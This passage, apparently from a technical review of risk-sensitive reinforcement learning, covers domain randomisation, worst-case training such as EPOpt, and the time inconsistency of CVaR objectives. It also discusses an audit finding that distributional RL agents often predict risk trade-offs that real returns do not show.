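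These results are good evidence that standard training can make an agent too sure of what it has learned from a few levels. They are weaker evidence about what happens when the environment changes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, classify the gap between training levels and new ones as an error from a changed environment, but in Procgen the same generator produces both. LEEP's samples also contain only what is in the training levels, so if none of those levels had a slippery floor, all four policies could agree on the ledge.

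### Training in many simulators

Designers can vary the training environment through domain randomisation. Before each training episode, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as friction, mass or lighting, and the agent learns a single policy for all of them. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes the aim as making the real environment less likely to fall outside the range covered in training. The same study applies the method to software agents, simulating failed calls to other programs instead of faulty motors.

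Domain randomisation turns train-test mismatch into randomness during training. If a fifth of the training episodes use the slippery floor, the robot falls in 8.4% of its ledge crossings, and an ordinary algorithm that maximises mean return learns to take the wide route. The ranges the designer chooses act as her belief about the environment, even if she doesn't think of them that way.

According to the review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a 2017 system trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions could locate real objects to within about 1.5 cm. But researchers working on a four-legged robot in 2018 found that randomising its physics wasn't enough. They first had to build a better model of its motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

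Recent tests on real robots also show large gains, though the robots often still fail. *AffordSim* (2026) trained policies on simulated demonstrations of putting a banana on a plate, then tested them on a real robot with the banana placed anywhere within a 10 cm window. Four policies made ten attempts each. When the banana's training position was fixed, they succeeded in 2 of the 40 attempts. With training windows of 10, 15, 20 and 30 cm, they succeeded in 7, 10, 12 and 11. Training on a wider range than the test required seems to have helped up to a point, but the wider windows also had more demonstrations (2,700 at 30 cm, against 300 at 10 cm), so the range may not explain the whole gain.

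The benefit also depends on what the designer varies. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), changing the camera position and table height helped more than changing the background, lighting or clutter, and varying everything at once worked best. Changing the background or camera position every video frame, instead of once per episode, raised real-world success by a further 3–8%. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports a larger gain from real data in one project, where training on real and simulated demonstrations together raised average success on six real tasks from 45% to 83%.

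The theoretical support is weaker. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that the known limits on how much performance a policy can lose between randomised simulators and reality apply only when the agent has finitely many actions. They therefore don't cover most robots, which can vary the force on a joint continuously.

### Giving the worst simulators more weight

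A policy can do well on average over many simulators and still fail in some of them. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) therefore trains a policy to maximise its mean return in the fraction of simulators where it does worst. In each round, the algorithm draws 240 simulators, runs the policy once in each, and updates it using only the runs with the lowest returns, which is 24 runs if the fraction is 10%. Early in training it uses all the runs, because the policy can't learn from failed runs until it has trained on some successful ones.

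The algorithm doesn't quite match its stated aim, because it selects the worst individual runs rather than the simulators with the worst mean return. A run may be bad only because of bad luck, which a simulator's mean return averages out. When b is 0.2, the worst tenth of floors are all slippery, and the narrow route's mean return on them is −3.44. The worst tenth of its runs, drawn from both kinds of floor, averages −40.6. The difference matters less for the simulated robots that Rajeswaran and colleagues used, whose physics involved little chance.

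The next table shows the return of one of these robots, a one-legged hopper, when Rajeswaran and colleagues varied its mass, ground friction, joint damping and inertia.

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average settings | 1710 | 414 |
| Many simulators, all runs | 3224 | 1354 |
| Many simulators, worst 20% of runs | 3097 | 1833 |
| Many simulators, worst 10% of runs | 3063 | 2848 |
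| Many simulators, worst 5% of runs | 2889 | 2633 |

Averaging over simulators nearly doubled the mean return. Concentrating on the worst tenth then doubled the 10th-percentile return and lowered the mean by only 5%. More caution lowered both, perhaps because the policy had too few runs to learn from.

### Combining beliefs with risk measures

EPOpt already departs from pure averaging, and other hybrids differ in where they apply caution. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies CVaR only to the belief, averaging the mean returns of the worst environments. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply a single CVaR to the total return, which covers both chance and ignorance of the environment. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, the two-layer scheme of December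 2025, uses an inner risk measure for chance and an outer one for model uncertainty. A policymaker could apply the same two layers by calculating the average income of the poorest 5% under each plausible income distribution, then averaging the lowest half of those figures.

The choice between these objectives can determine the route. The table assumes a single crossing and only a 5% chance that the floor is slippery. The wide route is worth 5 under every objective.

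| Objective | Narrow route | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over floors and runs | 6.51 | Narrow |
| Mean return on the worst half of floors | 5.99 | Narrow |
| Mean return on the worst tenth of floors | 1.80 | Wide |
| CVaR at 0.1 on each floor, then the mean over floors | −21.2 | Wide |
| CVaR at 0.1 on each floor, then the worst half of floors | −22.7 | Wide |
| CVaR at 0.1 over floors and runs together | −24.9 | Wide |

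Rigter and colleagues prove that the adversary's budget described by Chow and colleagues extends from the transitions to the belief. The adversary can now multiply the probability of the environment by δ, as well as those of the transitions by ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on, subject to

δ × ξ₁ × ξ₂ × … ≤ 1/α

At α = 0.1, doubling the probability of a bad environment leaves a factor of 5 for bad luck inside it.

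Rigter and colleagues tested planners on a betting game in which a player starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The player doesn't know the chance of winning but believes it averages 10/11. A planner that maximised the mean finished with 59.36 on average and with nothing in the worst 3% of games. The planner that used CVaR at level 0.03 finished with about 10 almost every time, which suggests that it hardly bet. At level 0.2, the planner averaged 46.84 and raised the average of the worst fifth of games from 17.07 to 20.09, but it still lost everything in the worst 3%.

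Another planner replaced the belief with the average chance of winning and also lost everything in the worst 3% of games, even though it used CVaR at level 0.03. If the chance of winning is exactly 10/11 in every round, six losses in a row happen about once in 1.8 million games. Under the player's actual belief, they happen about once in 54, because the game may be one in which the player loses nearly every round. A planner that treats each round as a fresh draw from the belief underestimates the risk of such a losing streak.

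The two-layer scheme averages in a similar way. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* reapplies both risk measures at every step and holds the belief fixed during planning, so it can't account for the possibility that one bad environment lasts for a whole run. The agent updates its belief between stages of training, but it explores by taking occasional random actions rather than by working out which information would be useful.

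In a test on real prices, an agent hedged options on two Chinese stock indices, averaging over random outcomes. It lost 95.62 and 98.95 when it also averaged over model uncertainty, and 401.23 and 189.86 when it used CVaR for model uncertainty instead. Hedging with a standard formula lost 454.86 and 253.25, more than either version. Each result covers only one year of prices, so the test can't show whether the more cautious CVaR agent would have done better in a crash.

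Planning over whole runs avoids these shortcuts but takes much more computation. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of a run, and Rigter and colleagues' planner needed 205 to 256 seconds of simulation per journey on a small road map. They also drew every test environment from the planner's own prior, so their results don't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

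### When the belief leaves out the true environment

Neither Bayes' rule nor CVaR can raise a probability of zero. Suppose the designer believes that the probability of a slip, p, is either 0.02 or 0.05. The ledge is the better route at both values, so the robot takes it whatever weights she gives them. If the real p is 0.20, the robot's falls shift the belief towards 0.05, but no number of falls can make it choose the wide route.

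The designer can respond by giving a small probability to a wide range of floors. This works, but the robot may fall several times while it learns. If the designer gives p = 0.20 a probability of 1% and p = 0.02 the remaining 99%, a robot on the slippery floor needs about 20 crossings, with four or five falls, before b passes 19%.

Rajeswaran and colleagues offer evidence for two other replies. In one experiment, they kept the hopping robot's mass fixed in training and varied only its other properties. The policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when they also varied the mass. So preparing for some differences can help with others. In another experiment, they started with a belief that was far from the test robot's actual properties and updated it with data from that robot. After five episodes, the policy could hop for a whole episode without falling. They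 estimate that learning without a model would have taken more than 20,000 episodes to match the policy they had after 11 episodes.

Both replies have limits. Rajeswaran and colleagues' initial belief gave the true values almost no probability, so they had to search the whole range evenly to find the right settings. They call this a general drawback of Bayesian adaptation. *Physical AI* similarly points out that methods that widen the range of simulators during training can vary only the parameters somebody chose to randomise. For example, if a simulator has adjustable friction but no loose objects, the agent will never encounter a box on the ledge during training.

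Worst-case planners share this problem, but the Bayesian view also needs weights. Two designers who agree on the list of floors will still send the robot by different routes if one gives b a probability of 15% and the other 25%. Training data can't determine which probability is right if the robot has never been in the building.

### A single run with high stakes

Rigter considers the mean sufficient for most applications, but not for safety-critical ones. He gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but seriously harms a few. A patient who receives it only once can't offset the harm with better results from other treatments.

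A Bayesian can reply that this is a question about how bad the harm is. For a single crossing with b at 0.2, the robot falls with probability 0.084. The fall is equally bad whether it comes from an unexpectedly wet floor or from bad luck on a dry one, and the mean counts both. The third route from the previous section, which had a 1% chance of a return of −1,000, beat the wide route by only 0.15 on average. If the designer had valued the loss at −1,015, the mean would have favoured the wide route. Likewise, a bettor who maximised the average logarithm of her final money would never risk all of it, but she could still make smaller bets.

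This reply is sound if the designer can put a number on the harm, and that number has a more direct meaning than a CVaR level. For rare disasters, though, she has to multiply a very small probability by a very large loss, and she may be wrong about each by a factor of ten. If she instead sets a hard limit on the probability of disaster, she doesn't have to put a number on the loss, but she still has to estimate the probability. For the medical case, Rigter suggests letting each patient choose, which works because patients can weigh the harm for themselves.

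## Whether the tail of the return can be optimised one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise the mean return by working backwards one step at a time, because a plan with the highest mean return for the whole run also has the highest mean return from every state it can reach. The rewards already collected add the same constant to every remaining option, so they don't affect which option is best. They do affect the choice when the goal is to maximise CVaR, because they help determine whether the current run belongs to the worst fraction α.

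### A plan that looks wrong halfway

Suppose the robot has to take a lift before it reaches the two routes. Half the time the lift is stuck, and the delay subtracts 20 from the return. The robot then chooses between the wide route, which adds 5, and the narrow one, which usually adds 10 but subtracts 50 with probability 0.0494. A plan specifies which route to take if the lift was stuck and which to take if it wasn't.

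| Route without a delay | Route after a delay | CVaR of the whole return at 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Wide | −15.00 | −9.29 |
| Wide | Narrow | −12.96 | −7.83 |
| Narrow | Wide | −16.73 | −9.97 |
| Narrow | Narrow | −14.94 | −8.52 |

The best plan at both levels is to take the wide route normally and the ledge after a delay. At level 0.5, the worst half of the runs under this plan are exactly the delayed ones. After a delay, every outcome therefore counts, so the robot should maximise its mean return by taking the ledge. Without a delay, only a fall could put the run in the worst half, so the robot should stay off the ledge.

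Suppose the robot reconsiders its plan when it reaches the routes, applying CVaR to the rest of the run. At level 0.5, the narrow route is worth 4.07 and the wide one 5, so after a delay the robot takes the wide route instead of the planned narrow one. At level 0.7, the narrow route is worth 5.77, so when there was no delay the robot takes it instead of the planned wide one.

This is the time inconsistency of CVaR. Rigter notes that it can make the best policy depend on more than the current state. If the robot sees only its position, it can't tell whether it was delayed, so it can't follow the best plan. At level 0.5, the best it can do is always take the ledge, which gives a CVaR of −14.94.

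### Applying CVaR afresh at every step

One way out is to change the objective. The agent applies CVaR to each step's outcome and passes the result back to the step before:

v(s) = max over a of CVaR_α[ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

Researchers call this "dynamic" risk and the CVaR of the whole return "static" risk. Delage (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making* that static measures are easy to interpret but can be inconsistent over time, while dynamic measures are consistent but can be hard to interpret.

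The dual form shows that the step-by-step formula is a case of robust value iteration, in which an adversary can make each next state up to 1/α times as likely. The agent therefore maximises its mean return in the worst environment of a rectangular set. Chow and colleagues credit this equivalence to Osogami (2012).

Zhang, Hu and Li extend it to a wider class of risk measures in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023). In their version, an adversary can choose any transition probabilities but is penalised for moving away from the expected ones. They apply the risk measure only to the next state and average over the policy's random actions, so the worst case leaves out the robot's own wrong steps unless the designer models them as part of the environment.

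Pessimism builds up because the worst outcomes can be assumed at every step. Suppose a corridor has several doors, each of which sticks with probability 0.1, adding 1 to the loss. The table compares the two kinds of CVaR of the loss at level 0.1.

| Doors | Mean loss | Whole-run CVaR | Step-by-step CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.90 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.85 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 4.57 | 20 |

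With ten doors, the step-by-step agent plans as if every door will stick, which happens once in ten billion runs. The designer can choose a milder level, but the level that matches the whole-run figures depends on the length of the run. It is about 0.35 for ten doors and 0.44 for twenty.

But step-by-step CVaR isn't always the more pessimistic of the two. Suppose the ledge has five sections, the robot slips on each with probability 0.01, and it takes no wrong steps. A slip ends the run at −50, so falls can't add up from step to step the way small losses can. At level 0.1, whole-run CVaR raises the total probability of a fall tenfold, from 0.049 to 0.49, and gives the ledge a value of −19.4. Step-by-step CVaR raises the probability of each slip to 0.1, which makes the total probability of a fall 0.41 and gives a value of −14.6.

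### Remembering the reward so far

Another way out keeps the original objective and gives the agent a memory. It uses a third way of writing CVaR, where Z is the return of the whole run:

CVaR(α) = max over z of [ z − E[(z − Z)⁺] / α ]

Here z is a target return, and (z − Z)⁺ is the shortfall, which is z − Z if the run misses the target and zero otherwise. For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimise the mean shortfall, and a mean can be minimised one step at a time. The agent needs to know how much of the target is left, so the state includes a number b that starts at z and falls by the reward at each step. (With discounting, the agent also divides b by γ.)

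In the lift example at level 0.5, a target of −10 gives the best plan:

1. After a delay, the robot has lost 20, so it needs 10 from the rest of the run. The wide route always falls short by 5. The narrow route falls short by 60 with probability 0.0494, or by 2.96 on average, so the robot takes the ledge.
2. Without a delay, the robot can afford to lose 10. The wide route never falls short, and the narrow one does so by 1.98 on average, so the robot takes the wide route.
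3. The mean shortfall over both cases is 0.5 × 2.96 = 1.48, and the CVaR is −10 − 1.48/0.5 = −12.96, the best value in the table.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) credits this method to Bäuerle and Ott (2011) and calls the added number a "stock". The agent can use the stock to tell how its next action will affect the return distribution as seen from the start. The method is correct, and researchers still build on it. For example, *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses it with rewards learned from human judgements and limits the target to the range of possible returns.

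Tracking the stock makes the calculation harder, because the stock can take any value within a range that depends on the task, and the agent has to find the best starting target as well as the best actions. In Bäuerle and Ott's form, the learning signal is also sparse, since the shortfall is known only when the run ends. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) rewrites the objective in an exactly equivalent form that spreads the signal over the steps, and proves that the new update converges from any starting guess. Its experiments cover only problems small enough for every value to be stored in a table.

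### Remembering the risk level

Chow and colleagues tried to avoid an unbounded stock by adding the current risk level to the state instead. They started from a result by Pflug and Pichler, which holds for any fixed policy:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(Z | s′)

The multipliers ξ change the probabilities of the next states, as in the dual form, and also the risk level used from those states on. In the lift example at level 0.5, the worst case doubles the probability of a delay. If there is a delay, the level rises to 1 and the robot maximises the mean from then on. If there is no delay, the level falls to 0 and only the worst outcome matters.

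A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid of levels can serve any task. The method was also meant to find the best policies for all starting levels in a single calculation. Chow and colleagues chose actions by putting a maximum over actions inside the minimum at each step, and they claimed to prove that the resulting policy was optimal. Many later papers relied on the method, including one by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes on Bayes-adaptive planning.

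The method does find the best plan in the lift example. But Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that it can fail however fine the grid. In one of their counterexamples, the agent has an even chance of starting in a state where it receives 200 for certain. Otherwise it has to choose one of three options:

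- a large gamble, which pays 600 with probability 0.75 and −600 with probability 0.25
- nothing, which pays 0
- a small gamble, which pays 400 or −100 with equal chance

At level 0.5, the worst half of the runs with the large gamble includes the 12.5% that lose 600 and another 37.5% that return 200. The CVaR is therefore (0.125 × (−600) + 0.375 × 200) / 0.5 = 0. Taking nothing also has a CVaR of 0. The small gamble has a CVaR of 50, so it is the best choice.

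In the method, nature instead decides how much probability to shift towards the state where the agent has a choice, and this sets the risk level there. The table gives the mean return from each option at three of these levels, when nature also makes the gambles turn out as badly as the level allows.

| Option | Level 0.25 | Level 0.5 | Level 1 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | 0 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
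| Nothing | 150 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Small gamble | 125 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Best option at each level | 150 | 100 | 300 | 100 |

Intermediate levels don't change the lowest values. The true CVaR of an option is the lowest value in its row, because the agent must choose an option before nature chooses the worst level for it. The method instead takes the best option at each level and then the lowest of those results, as if the agent could choose after seeing the level. This gives the 100 in the bottom row. At each level, the method selects either nothing or the large gamble, both of which have a true CVaR of 0, and never the small gamble.

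Hau and colleagues also prove that raising the stakes of the large gamble can make the loss arbitrarily large, and that a problem of this kind exists for every α strictly between 0 and 1. The same approach does work for VaR, because VaR can be written as a maximum over risk levels. Swapping the order of two maxima doesn't change the result, whereas swapping a maximum and a minimum can.

### Why the reported value is too high

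Godbout and Durand looked for the cause in a simpler task, computing the CVaR of a given policy. They define the "evaluation gap" as the method's value for a policy minus the policy's true CVaR. They prove that this gap is never negative, so the method can make a policy look safer than it is, but not riskier.

In the counterexample, the method's policy takes the large gamble when the risk level is above 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The method calculates that the level stays at 0.5, so the agent always takes nothing. The worst half of its runs therefore pay 0, and counting only those runs means raising the level to 1. But the policy would take the large gamble at level 1, so the calculation never pairs "nothing" with that level. It therefore misses the true worst case and gives 100.

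Godbout and Durand prove that the gap is zero exactly when some worst case for the whole run can be broken into risk levels that agree with the policy's own actions. This always holds if the policy ignores the risk level, and it can hold even if the policy uses it. For example, a policy that takes the small gamble at level 0.5 or above, and nothing below that, gets a value of 50, which is its true CVaR.

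Even with perfect evaluation, no single policy would be optimal for all starting levels. The best choice is not to gamble if the agent starts at 0.25, the small gamble if it starts at 0.5, and the large gamble if it starts at 0.75. Yet the risk level at the moment of choice is 0.5 in all three cases, so a single policy would have to choose three different actions at the same level. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each starting level. They leave open whether every policy has a version without a gap.

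Chow and colleagues' robustness result still holds, because it concerns the true CVaR of a fixed policy, however that policy was found. Their navigation results also hold, because they counted failures in actual test runs, though a better policy may have existed. But a designer can't assume that the guarantee applies to the value the method outputs. In the counterexample, the mean return can drop to 0 if the agent takes nothing, even though the method's value of 100 seems to guarantee a mean of at least 100 when no run becomes more than twice as likely. To get a reliable number, the designer has to run the finished policy many times and calculate the CVaR from its returns.

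### The shortcut in deep agents

Many deep agents use neither kind of memory. At each state, an agent that uses the implicit quantile network, for instance, picks the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR. It considers the whole remaining return, as a whole-run method would, but it does not account for the past and resets the risk level to its original value at every step.

As a result, it optimises neither objective. In the lift example at level 0.5, this agent always takes the wide route, which gives a whole-run CVaR of −15 instead of −12.96. Always taking the ledge would be slightly better. The agent also fails on the step-by-step objective. Suppose the robot can avoid the corridor with ten doors by taking a detour with a reward of −5. At level 0.1, the agent estimates the corridor's CVaR at −2.85 and goes through the doors, but a step-by-step planner values the corridor at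 −10 and takes the detour.

The shortcut is harmless when the agent makes its only choice before any chance event, as in the original two-route example. It becomes a problem when the agent must choose after a chance event, as in most long tasks. High scores for agents that use the shortcut can still show that caution helped, but they don't show that the agents maximised the CVaR of any quantity.

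The agent can address this with a small change: it takes the stock as an extra input and ranks actions by their mean shortfall below what is left of the target, instead of by a fresh CVaR. If its network outputs quantiles, it can compute this mean by averaging the shortfalls of the individual quantiles. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) cites recent work that learns return distributions with the stock in the state, but its own method adjusts the policy to improve the CVaR of the whole return. Chow and colleagues note that earlier gradient methods of this kind are guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. These methods also can't find the best plan in the lift example unless the policy receives the stock or some other record of the delay.

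Delage describes a method for VaR that learns a value for every combination of state, action and risk level. During training, the method draws the next risk level at random. When acting, the agent works out its current level from the rewards collected so far. The method is sound for VaR, but VaR ignores how bad the worst outcomes are if they are rare enough.

Achab and Neu (2021), in *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming*, store two numbers for each action, the average of the worst fraction α of returns and the average of the rest. Their update can be interpreted as a robust MDP that doesn't need the usual rectangular sets. However, it compresses the distribution to two numbers again at every step, so the lower number is not necessarily the CVaR of the whole return.

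### Choosing between the objectives

The CVaR of the whole return suits tasks where only the total matters and nobody will change the plan midway, such as a fund judged on its result at the end of the year. Its level is easy to interpret as the share of runs that the designer worries about. But the designer has to accept what the plan does after bad luck. In the lift example, the delayed robot takes the ledge because its run already counts as a bad one. An operator who sees only that robot might reasonably stop it, and if operators always do so, the CVaR falls back to −15. A policy that accepts more risk once a patient's operation has started badly could be indefensible.

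Step-by-step CVaR is a better fit when the agent must be able to justify each decision from the current state alone, or when conditions can change independently from one step to the next. A delivery robot that meets new traffic at every junction is closer to the second case than one that crosses the same wet floor all day. Step-by-step CVaR is a poor fit for long tasks with many small losses, where it makes the agent plan for runs that will practically never occur.

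People may not follow either rule exactly. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, applied the conventional distributional form of CVaR to human choices in a two-stage laboratory task. They found substantial risk aversion in what had looked like a tendency to repeat earlier choices, and then described alternatives that are consistent over time.

If the harm comes from one identifiable event, such as a fall, the designer can instead raise the penalty for that event, as supporters of the Bayesian view suggest. She is then maximising a mean, so the robot takes the same route whether or not the lift was stuck, and it never needs to change its plan on the way.

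## Whether learned return distributions report real risk

A designer who raises the penalty for a fall can check the number against a repair bill. CVaR is harder to check because the agent calculates it from a return distribution learned by a neural network. The calculations for the two routes used the exact distribution. Errors in a learned distribution do no harm if they leave the ranking of the actions unchanged, so the distribution has to be accurate mainly in the states where an error would change the agent's choice.

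Hari Prasad's *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (July 2026) compared the returns that trained agents predicted with the returns they received from the same states.

### Where two distributions cross

To find the states that matter, Prasad takes the two actions with the highest predicted means, μ₁ and μ₂, and calculates

excess gap = W(Z₁, Z₂) − |μ₁ − μ₂|

Z₁ and Z₂ are the predicted returns. W is again the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average difference between the two actions' quantiles at the same level.

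On the training floor, the wide route is better by 55 in the worst 4.94% of outcomes, and the narrow route is better by 5 in the rest. W is therefore 0.0494 × 55 + 0.9506 × 5 ≈ 7.47. The means differ by 2.04, which leaves an excess gap of 5.43. If the robot could never fall, the narrow route would be better at every quantile, W would equal the difference in means, and the gap would be zero. Choosing by CVaR at any level would then give the same route as choosing by the mean.

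A positive gap means that the choice can depend on the attitude to risk, but not necessarily at every level of α. For example, the robot's choice changes only when α is below about 0.59.

### Restarting a game thousands of times

Prasad trained 33 agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games: 15 with QR-DQN, nine with C51 and nine with IQN. The games were Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix, all of which contain some chance. The audit of each agent ran as follows:

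1. Collect 2,000 states from the agent's own play and rank them by the excess gap in its predictions.
2. Select 49 states from across the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%.
3. For each of the two actions, restart the game 2,000 times from stored copies of the state, force that action, and let the agent play on.
4. Compare the excess gap in the real returns with the predicted one.

Two halves of the runs for a single action can differ only by chance, so the audit confirms a trade-off if the real gap is larger than the gap between those halves. It refutes a predicted trade-off if the predicted gap is above the 97.5th percentile of the real gap, which it estimates by resampling the runs. It neither confirms nor refutes many small predicted gaps.

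Two earlier versions of the audit gave convincing but wrong answers. In one, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so every restart played out the same future and all predicted risk looked false. In the other, Prasad used 200 runs and a fixed threshold of 0.05, which "confirmed" two-thirds of the trade-offs, all of which were noise. Two samples of 200 runs from the same distribution can easily differ. In one highly variable Breakout state, the gap between them averaged about 0.07 and exceeded 0.22 one time in twenty.

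### Large trade-offs that weren't there

The table gives the share of predicted trade-offs in the top 2% of the ranking that the audit refuted.

| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

In the rest of the ranking, the share was between 5% and 20%, partly because small gaps are hard to refute. After correcting for the number of tests, the audit did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states. The average correlation between predicted and real gaps was between −0.11 and 0.08 for every algorithm and game.

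The clearest errors came from Breakout states in which the agent had already lost the ball. All 2,000 futures then gave the same return, yet the networks predicted two crossing distributions, with gaps of up to 0.44. Such states made up 20% of the top-ranked Breakout states for QR-DQN.

Prasad also shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predicted gaps among its audited states. The audit refuted 79% of the top gaps before shuffling and 81% after, so the networks placed their largest gaps no better than chance. But if hardly any state contains a real trade-off, no placement can be much better than another, which weakens both this comparison and the low correlations as evidence. The audit firmly establishes that the agents predicted large trade-offs where there were none, but not whether they would have noticed real ones.

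### A game with known gambles

A second game, RiskyGrid, helps to answer that. The agent walks down a corridor of ten steps. At each step it can take a safe reward of 0.5 or gamble for 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g with equal chance. The agent can see g, which varies between 0 and 2 along the corridor. Both actions have the same mean reward, so they differ only in risk.

Here the audit confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 states, and the other four all had g = 0. The correlation between predicted and real gaps was 0.92, and choosing by the learned CVaR gave the safer action at least 99% of the time. In a weaker version, with g between 0 and 0.4, the audit confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs at every size, and the correlation was 0.89.

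The control shows that the audit can detect risk and that QR-DQN can learn real risk when conditions are unusually favourable. In the control, the agent could see the stakes and each gamble's reward arrived immediately. But a robot that steps onto a ledge may fall many time steps later, and its network has to carry that risk back through a long series of predictions.

### Picking the safer action

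Prasad then tested whether CVaR calculated from the predictions leads to safer choices. The test used top-ranked states where restarts showed a clear difference between the two actions' real CVaR at level 0.1. The table shows how often each rule picked the action with the higher real CVaR.

| Game | QR-DQN, learned CVaR | QR-DQN, learned mean | C51, learned CVaR | C51, learned mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
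| Breakout | 81% | 44% | 65% | 71% |
| Seaquest | 34% | 63% | 28% | 56% |
| Asterix | 52% | 48% | 36% | 57% |

In Breakout, choices based on QR-DQN's learned CVaR fell short of the best choice by an average of 0.20 in real CVaR, compared with 1.36 for choices based on its learned mean. In Seaquest, the learned CVaR did worse than the mean, with shortfalls of 0.65 and 0.30 respectively. IQN's learned CVaR also did better than the mean in Breakout (79% against 42%) and worse in Asterix (47% against 73%). Prasad found no way for a user to tell which case applied, other than knowing the game.

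Each percentage rests on only 14 to 35 states. QR-DQN's result in Seaquest would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time, though the evidence there was stronger at level 0.25, where the agent chose correctly only 24% of the time. The test may also reveal less about risk than it appears to, because the audit confirmed no crossing distributions in these games. In many of the states, one action may have been better at every level, so picking the "safer" action would only require finding the better one, without giving up any mean return.

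### Where the false spread comes from

The three algorithms represent distributions differently but made the same kind of error. Prasad therefore suspects that the error comes from how they all learn. Each network is trained on its own predictions for the next state, while both the predictions and the policy keep changing. The same type of network could fit the true distributions when Prasad trained it on them directly. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Groom, Darvariu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that C51 and IQN closely reproduced return distributions with two to four peaks when they learned from freshly sampled returns.

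The errors also seem specific to individual training runs. When one QR-DQN agent predicted a large gap, the median gap predicted by the four others trained on the same game was only 3.8% as large in the same state. More training didn't help. In Breakout, the audit refuted 81% of the top gaps after 500,000 steps and 83% after three million, although the average score rose from 8.6 to 14.4.

Ranking the states makes the problem worse. If all 2,000 predicted gaps were random errors, the top 2% would be the 40 largest errors, so a designer who inspects the apparently riskiest states first would start with the worst predictions.

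Similarly, an agent that learns from the next action with the highest predicted mean tends to pick actions whose returns it overestimates. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) notes that this distorts whole regions of the return distribution, and trains two networks to limit the overestimation.

### What quantile learning converges to

Some error remains even without a neural network. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland et al., 2023) proves that the quantile method behind QR-DQN converges when the policy is fixed and the number of states is finite. But the distribution it converges to generally differs from the true return distribution.

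In their example, an agent moves at random between a state with a reward of 2 and a state with a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. If the algorithm uses only two quantiles, the upper one in the good state ends up learning from itself:

θ = 2 + 0.9θ, so θ = 20

A return of 20 would require the agent to stay in the good state forever, which has probability zero. The algorithm nevertheless gives it a probability of one half. With 100 quantiles, one is still at 20, but the distribution as a whole is close to the true one.

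Rowland and colleagues also bound the average error of the quantiles:

error ≤ (highest possible return − lowest possible return) / (2m(1 − γ))

Here m is the number of quantiles. Prasad's QR-DQN agents use 51. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the bound is then 98% of the range of possible returns, so it guarantees almost nothing. With 200 quantiles, it is 25%. The real error may be far smaller, and C51 doesn't have this defect, so the defect can't be the main cause of Prasad's results.

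More training brings the learned quantiles closer to the limit of the learning algorithm, not necessarily to the true quantiles of the return. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that, with suitable step sizes, the distance to that limit shrinks roughly as √(m/T), where m is the number of quantiles and T is the number of updates. Doubling the number of quantiles therefore requires about twice as many updates to get equally close to the limit.

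Another method does reach the true distribution when the number of states is finite. In *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) estimate the transition probabilities from data, then use them to calculate the return distribution. Halving their guaranteed bound on the error takes about four times as much data. They also construct confidence sets for the result.

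Small errors in the quantiles can cause large errors in CVaR. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) shows that the CVaR at level α can be wrong by up to δ/√α, where δ is the root-mean-square error over all quantiles. The CVaR error can be this large because all the quantile error may lie in the tail. With δ = 2, it can reach 6.3 at level 0.1 and 20 at level 0.01. An error of 6.3 wouldn't change the robot's choice of route on the training floor, where the two CVaRs are 24.6 apart. But the designer can find δ only by comparing the predictions with real returns.

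### Why scores improve anyway

Distributional agents often score well, which can make their predictions look more accurate than they are. Prasad cites Lyle, Bellemare and Castro (2019) as showing that these methods can help even when the distributions they learn are inaccurate.

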